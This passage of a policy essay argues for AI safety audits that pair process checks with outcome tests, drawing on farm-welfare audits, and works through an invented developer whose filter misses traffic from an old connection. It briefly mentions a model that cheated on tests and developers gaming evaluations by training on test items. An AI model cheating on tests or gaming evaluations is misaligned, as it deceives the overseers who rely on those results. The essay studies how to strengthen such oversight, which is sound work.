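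But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. In the slaughterhouse audits, the restaurant chains applied an industry standard but scored the plants and made the decisions themselves, so a plant that failed could not overrule McDonald's. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company under more financial pressure could lower its standard after seeing equally bad results.

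The case also leaves open how a developer should respond to a failed test. OpenAI could train the next model on cases like the ones GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and that model's scores might improve without much change in its behavior elsewhere. The best available outside check is Gray Swan's tracker, where GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, had the lowest cheating rate. Because the tracker's test items are private, training on the test is a less likely explanation for this result than it would be for a better score on OpenAI's own evaluations.

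## How to design an AI safety audit

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They first promised independent audits in September, in a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will soon have to write its auditor's instructions.

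The farm evidence supports an argument about what to put in them:

1. Compliance with a procedure is weak evidence of safety unless somebody has tested the link between the two.
2. Trained auditors can measure some outcomes reliably.
3. AI developers produce outcomes of this kind before serious harm occurs.
4. An audit should therefore pair process checks with outcome tests.

### How much a passed process check proves

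A process check is informative only if safe and unsafe developers pass it at different rates. Suppose 90 per cent of safe developers and 80 per cent of unsafe ones would pass a review of their documents. An auditor who began with even odds that a developer was safe would raise that chance to 53 per cent after a pass (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)) and lower it to 33 per cent after a fail (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2)). Because a fail changes the estimate much more than a pass, process checks are worth keeping even where they can't prove safety.

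Testing the link means measuring those two percentages. The biotin trials did roughly this for cattle feed, but nobody has done it for most of what safety frameworks require.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues for process audits because some faults don't show in the finished product. For example, tests of a model may not reveal that somebody tampered with its training data. The paper compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where regulators oversee the whole design process for the same reason. This is a good reason to check how a company screens its data, but it doesn't show that the screening works. An auditor could test the screening by planting a few harmless marked documents and counting how many the company catches.

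Testing the link across companies is close to impossible because there are so few of them. The Warwick researchers had nearly 39,000 farm inspections, while the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI companies. Suppose five of the nine follow some practice and five have good outcomes. If the practice makes no difference, the chance that these are the same five companies is 1 in 126, so a perfect match would be fairly strong evidence. If only four of the five match, the evidence mostly disappears, because chance alone would match at least four about one time in six (21 ÷ 126). Even a perfect match might only mean that the practice is adopted by careful companies, which would have had good outcomes without it.

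This objection has no good answer for practices that a whole company either has or lacks, such as a board safety committee. The link between these practices and safety will probably stay untested for years, and auditors should say so in their reports. Technical safeguards are easier to test, because an evaluator can send the same thousand requests to a system with its filter on and then off. The sample is then made up of requests rather than companies.

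### Which outcomes auditors can measure, and at what cost

In livestock welfare audits, trained observers agreed closely about bitten tails but not at all about swollen joints. Agreement among AI graders and human experts varies in a similar way, so the evidence supports only the claim that some outcomes can be scored reliably. An audit should use outcomes that need little judgement to score, such as whether an answer contains working instructions for an attack.

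The access that outcome tests need is a small expense, though developers may object to it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs at most $600,000, which is 0.12 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which Illinois will start to require audits. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because every outsider who can examine a model's internal workings could leak or steal them.

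Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, though someone would have to check that the summaries left out nothing important. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adds tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits. Many outcome tests don't need these precautions. To measure how often safeguards fail, an auditor mainly needs to query the system that customers use and a version with the filter switched off.

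### Outcomes that appear before the harm

A developer can count near misses, such as blocked thefts, and safeguards that fail in testing. These are the AI equivalents of the flammable releases at Texas City. But not every harm is preceded by events that can be counted. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, may develop over months of ordinary use, and the harm has begun by the time anyone can measure it.

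The farm analogy is weakest here because attackers also adapt, whereas lameness does not change in response to how it is assessed. A measured failure rate holds only for attackers about as capable as the auditor's own team, so an outcome test can prove that a safeguard is too weak, but not that it will withstand methods nobody has invented yet. Using new test requests and retesting promptly reduces this problem but does not remove it.

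AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Manheim and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5. Evaluators did not anticipate that people would use such models as agents until early 2023, when a program called AutoGPT chained several copies together to carry out multi-step plans. A review of OpenAI's procedures would probably have missed this too, so the objection applies to any audit that people treat as permanent, whether it uses outcome-based or process-based measures.

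Manheim and colleagues go further and call the creation of fixed audit standards "actively harmful". They want a standing board that keeps revising the methods. That would help with new risks, but constant revision would make it hard to compare results across years. Red Tractor could report a trend in lameness only because its assessors kept to one method. A board could keep a small set of tests unchanged and replace the others freely.

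### Why one kind of check is not enough

Using both outcome-based and process-based measures is worthwhile only if someone acts on the results. Restaurant chains stopped buying from slaughterhouses that failed their audits. The Soil Association counted lame cows but set no pass mark, and the counts had little visible effect on its decisions. Even the encouraging results from farms were collected without control groups, so we cannot infer from them how much an AI developer would improve if auditors measured its outcomes.

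The better reason to pair outcome tests with process records is that each can reveal problems the other misses. An outcome test can show that a safeguard fails even though staff followed the procedure. Process records can show that the company trained the model on the test cases, or that customers use a different version from the one the auditor tested.

Unlike AI audits, farm schemes can also be useful even if they misjudge many individual farms. Sampling fifty hens per farm gave Freedom Food a precise national figure, and a scheme that improves most farms helps most of the animals. An average over nine AI developers would be of little use. If eight have good safeguards and the ninth releases a model that helps people build weapons, the ninth may account for nearly all the harm. An AI audit therefore has to be right about each company. This requires larger samples and more checking than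 any farm gets, but it is practical because there are so few companies.

### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented developer, says on its website that its safeguards stop dangerous requests. An auditor could not test this claim, because it does not specify which requests are dangerous or how often the safeguards may fail. Larkfield therefore agrees to a narrower claim, that its released system gives harmful help less than 1 per cent of the time when somebody asks for help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. The system has two safeguards, the model's trained refusals and a separate filter that screens conversations.

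| Part of the audit | What happens at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Process evidence | The auditor compares the number of conversations in the billing records with the number in the filter's log, confirms that customers use the version under test, and searches the training data for test requests |
| Outcome test | The auditor sends 1,200 different requests, once each, through ordinary customer accounts. Outside specialists wrote the requests, and Larkfield has not seen them |
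| Validity checks | The auditor repeats the requests with the filter off, sends 400 harmless requests on similar subjects, and compares the test topics with what the filter has blocked in real use |
| Search for worst cases | Skilled testers spend 200 hours looking for a method that works repeatedly |
| Second team | Other auditors rescore every answer marked harmful and a random half of the rest, and rerun 300 requests with their own test software |
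| Expiry | The finding lapses after six months, or earlier if Larkfield changes the model or filter, connects a new tool, or gives four or more harmful answers in a monthly test of 300 new requests |
| Result that triggers action | Seven or more harmful answers, a method that works repeatedly, or any traffic that bypasses the filter. Larkfield must withdraw the claim and restrict the affected service until it passes a new test |

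The 1 per cent limit determines the sample size. By the rule of three, 300 requests without a failure would be enough to show, with about 95 per cent confidence, that a system is within the limit. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, well inside the limit, would pass this test only 41 per cent of the time. If the auditor uses 1,200 requests and allows up to six harmful answers, that system passes 93 per cent of the time, and a system at exactly 1 per cent passes less than 5 per cent of the time. These figures assume independent failures, which is why each request is different.

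Suppose the first team finds three harmful answers, a rate of 0.25 per cent. Larkfield passes unless the team missed at least four more. If it missed four, the second team would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one of them by rescoring a fifth of the remaining answers, and a 94 per cent chance by rescoring half. If the second team finds one that the first team missed, both teams score all 1,200.

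With the filter off, the same requests produce 40 harmful answers, including the three that got through before, so the test evidently responds to the filter it is meant to measure. The filter missed 3 of the 40, or 7.5 per cent, whereas Larkfield's documents give a miss rate of 1 per cent. The sample is small (the 95 per cent interval is about 1.6 to 20 per cent), but Larkfield's figure still looks too low for requests that draw harmful answers from the model.

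The auditor includes the 400 harmless requests to detect systems that pass by refusing everything. The auditor publishes the refusal rate on these requests beside the main result, so that customers can see how much usefulness they give up for safety.

The auditor then checks the records. According to Larkfield's policy, the filter screens every conversation. The billing system shows 40 million conversations since the last audit, but the filter's log shows 39.2 million, so 800,000 (2 per cent) never reached the filter. They came through an old connection that a few business customers still use. None of the auditor's test accounts used that connection, so the outcome test could not have found the gap.

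On the unscreened connection, the system gives harmful answers 3.3 per cent of the time, 13 times as often as elsewhere. If dangerous requests were spread evenly over all traffic, this would hardly affect the overall failure rate, which would be 0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 3.33 = 0.31 per cent. But people with bad intentions would favour the unscreened connection once one of them noticed it. Although Larkfield passed the outcome test, it has to withdraw its claim and close the connection.

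The monthly test is small but would catch a serious decline. A system whose rate of harmful answers stayed at 0.3 per cent would give four or more in about one month in 75, whereas one whose rate had risen to 3 per cent would do so in 98 per cent of months. The test would not catch a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. This audit also does not cover whether a thief could steal the model, which needs a separate test.

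### From one audit to a scheme

*Best practice framework for animal welfare certification schemes* (Main, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) applies continuous improvement to the scheme itself as well as its members. The scheme's managers plan which outcomes they want, carry out inspections, check both the process and the results, and change whatever isn't working. The framework includes requirements for resources and for outcomes, and calls for technical advice to farmers, outside scrutiny, and remedial action from farmers whose outcomes are consistently poor.

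Requiring results to be "consistently" bad is sensible when samples are small. The hen farm that would fail one visit in eight by chance would fail two in a row about one time in 64, if the samples are independent. AI auditors can run a larger test the next day, so they should not wait a year for a second bad result.

An AI scheme could follow the same cycle by recording which of its checks predicted later incidents. If developers that passed a check had as many incidents as those that failed it, the scheme could drop the check, though with so few developers it would need data from many releases to be sure. The framework is a proposal, and AI schemes should be careful in applying its advice to help members improve, because an auditor who sells a developer a new filter should not also test it.

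### Who pays the auditor

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can choose lenient ones. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) describe leniency as the typical weakness of such auditors, who want the company to hire them again. They cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut their pollution.

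This is better evidence about how to organise an audit than anything from farm schemes, because it comes from a randomised trial with a measured outcome. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the result cannot be attributed to payment alone.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress takes a weaker approach. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator might still favour the developer in the hope of getting next year's contract. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates criticised the draft for other reasons, mainly that it would make a dangerous model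 harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle funding and accreditation. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A central fund with random assignment of auditors seems the best candidate, though a developer will soon know all the firms if only two or three are qualified.

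### Who checks the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. UKAS has monitored certification bodies in British farming in a similar way for years, yet Red Tractor's assessors still recorded far fewer lame cows than researchers did. An AI oversight body would need to inspect each auditor's procedures and also rescore a sample of its work, as the second team does at Larkfield.

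The AI industry may set up its own body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one. The talks followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could start quickly and would have the expertise, but the companies it tested would have a say in how strict it was.

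| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Access | Who checks the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Accredited private auditors | Deep access to confidential information, more at higher assurance levels | A non-profit with government-approved standards |
| *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* | The company's own audit staff, an outside firm, or both | Unrestricted in principle, in tiers if outsiders take part | The company's board |
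| Manheim and colleagues | Independent auditors | Broad internal access, in confidence | An audit standards board |
| Stein and colleagues | Government for sensitive model tests; private firms for much of the rest | Extensive access to models and facilities | Government |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal or external use | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

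An internal audit department could do the frequent work, such as Larkfield's monthly test, because it is already inside the company and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* favors a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. A farm manager scored his own sows as less lame than the researchers did, which is a reason to have outsiders rescore some of the results.

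Stein and colleagues studied nine American and European audit regimes, including those for aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They found that governments tended to be more involved where the risks were severe and a few companies dominated. Based on this pattern, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance and security audits, and tests that only query the model. The study describes who does what in each industry but does not measure whether the regimes work.

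### Government evaluators and the federal bills

Three bills in Congress would put much of this into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
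| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) comes closest to the design argued for here because it would require both safety frameworks and direct tests of models. Its outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in November, includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

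Resident evaluators would have better access than visiting auditors, and the developer could not replace them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

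The government probably could not do the work at present. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The existing US body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government evaluator that is independent of the developer may still depend on politicians who want a model released or blocked.

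Having inspectors on site does not guarantee that they will catch problems either, as the failures of the federal inspectors at Hallmark/Westland showed. Government evaluators would need a second team to repeat part of their work as much as private evaluators do, preferably a team that reports to a different authority.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. Until then, the contracts that developers sign with their auditors will determine whether anyone tests outcomes and who can see the results.
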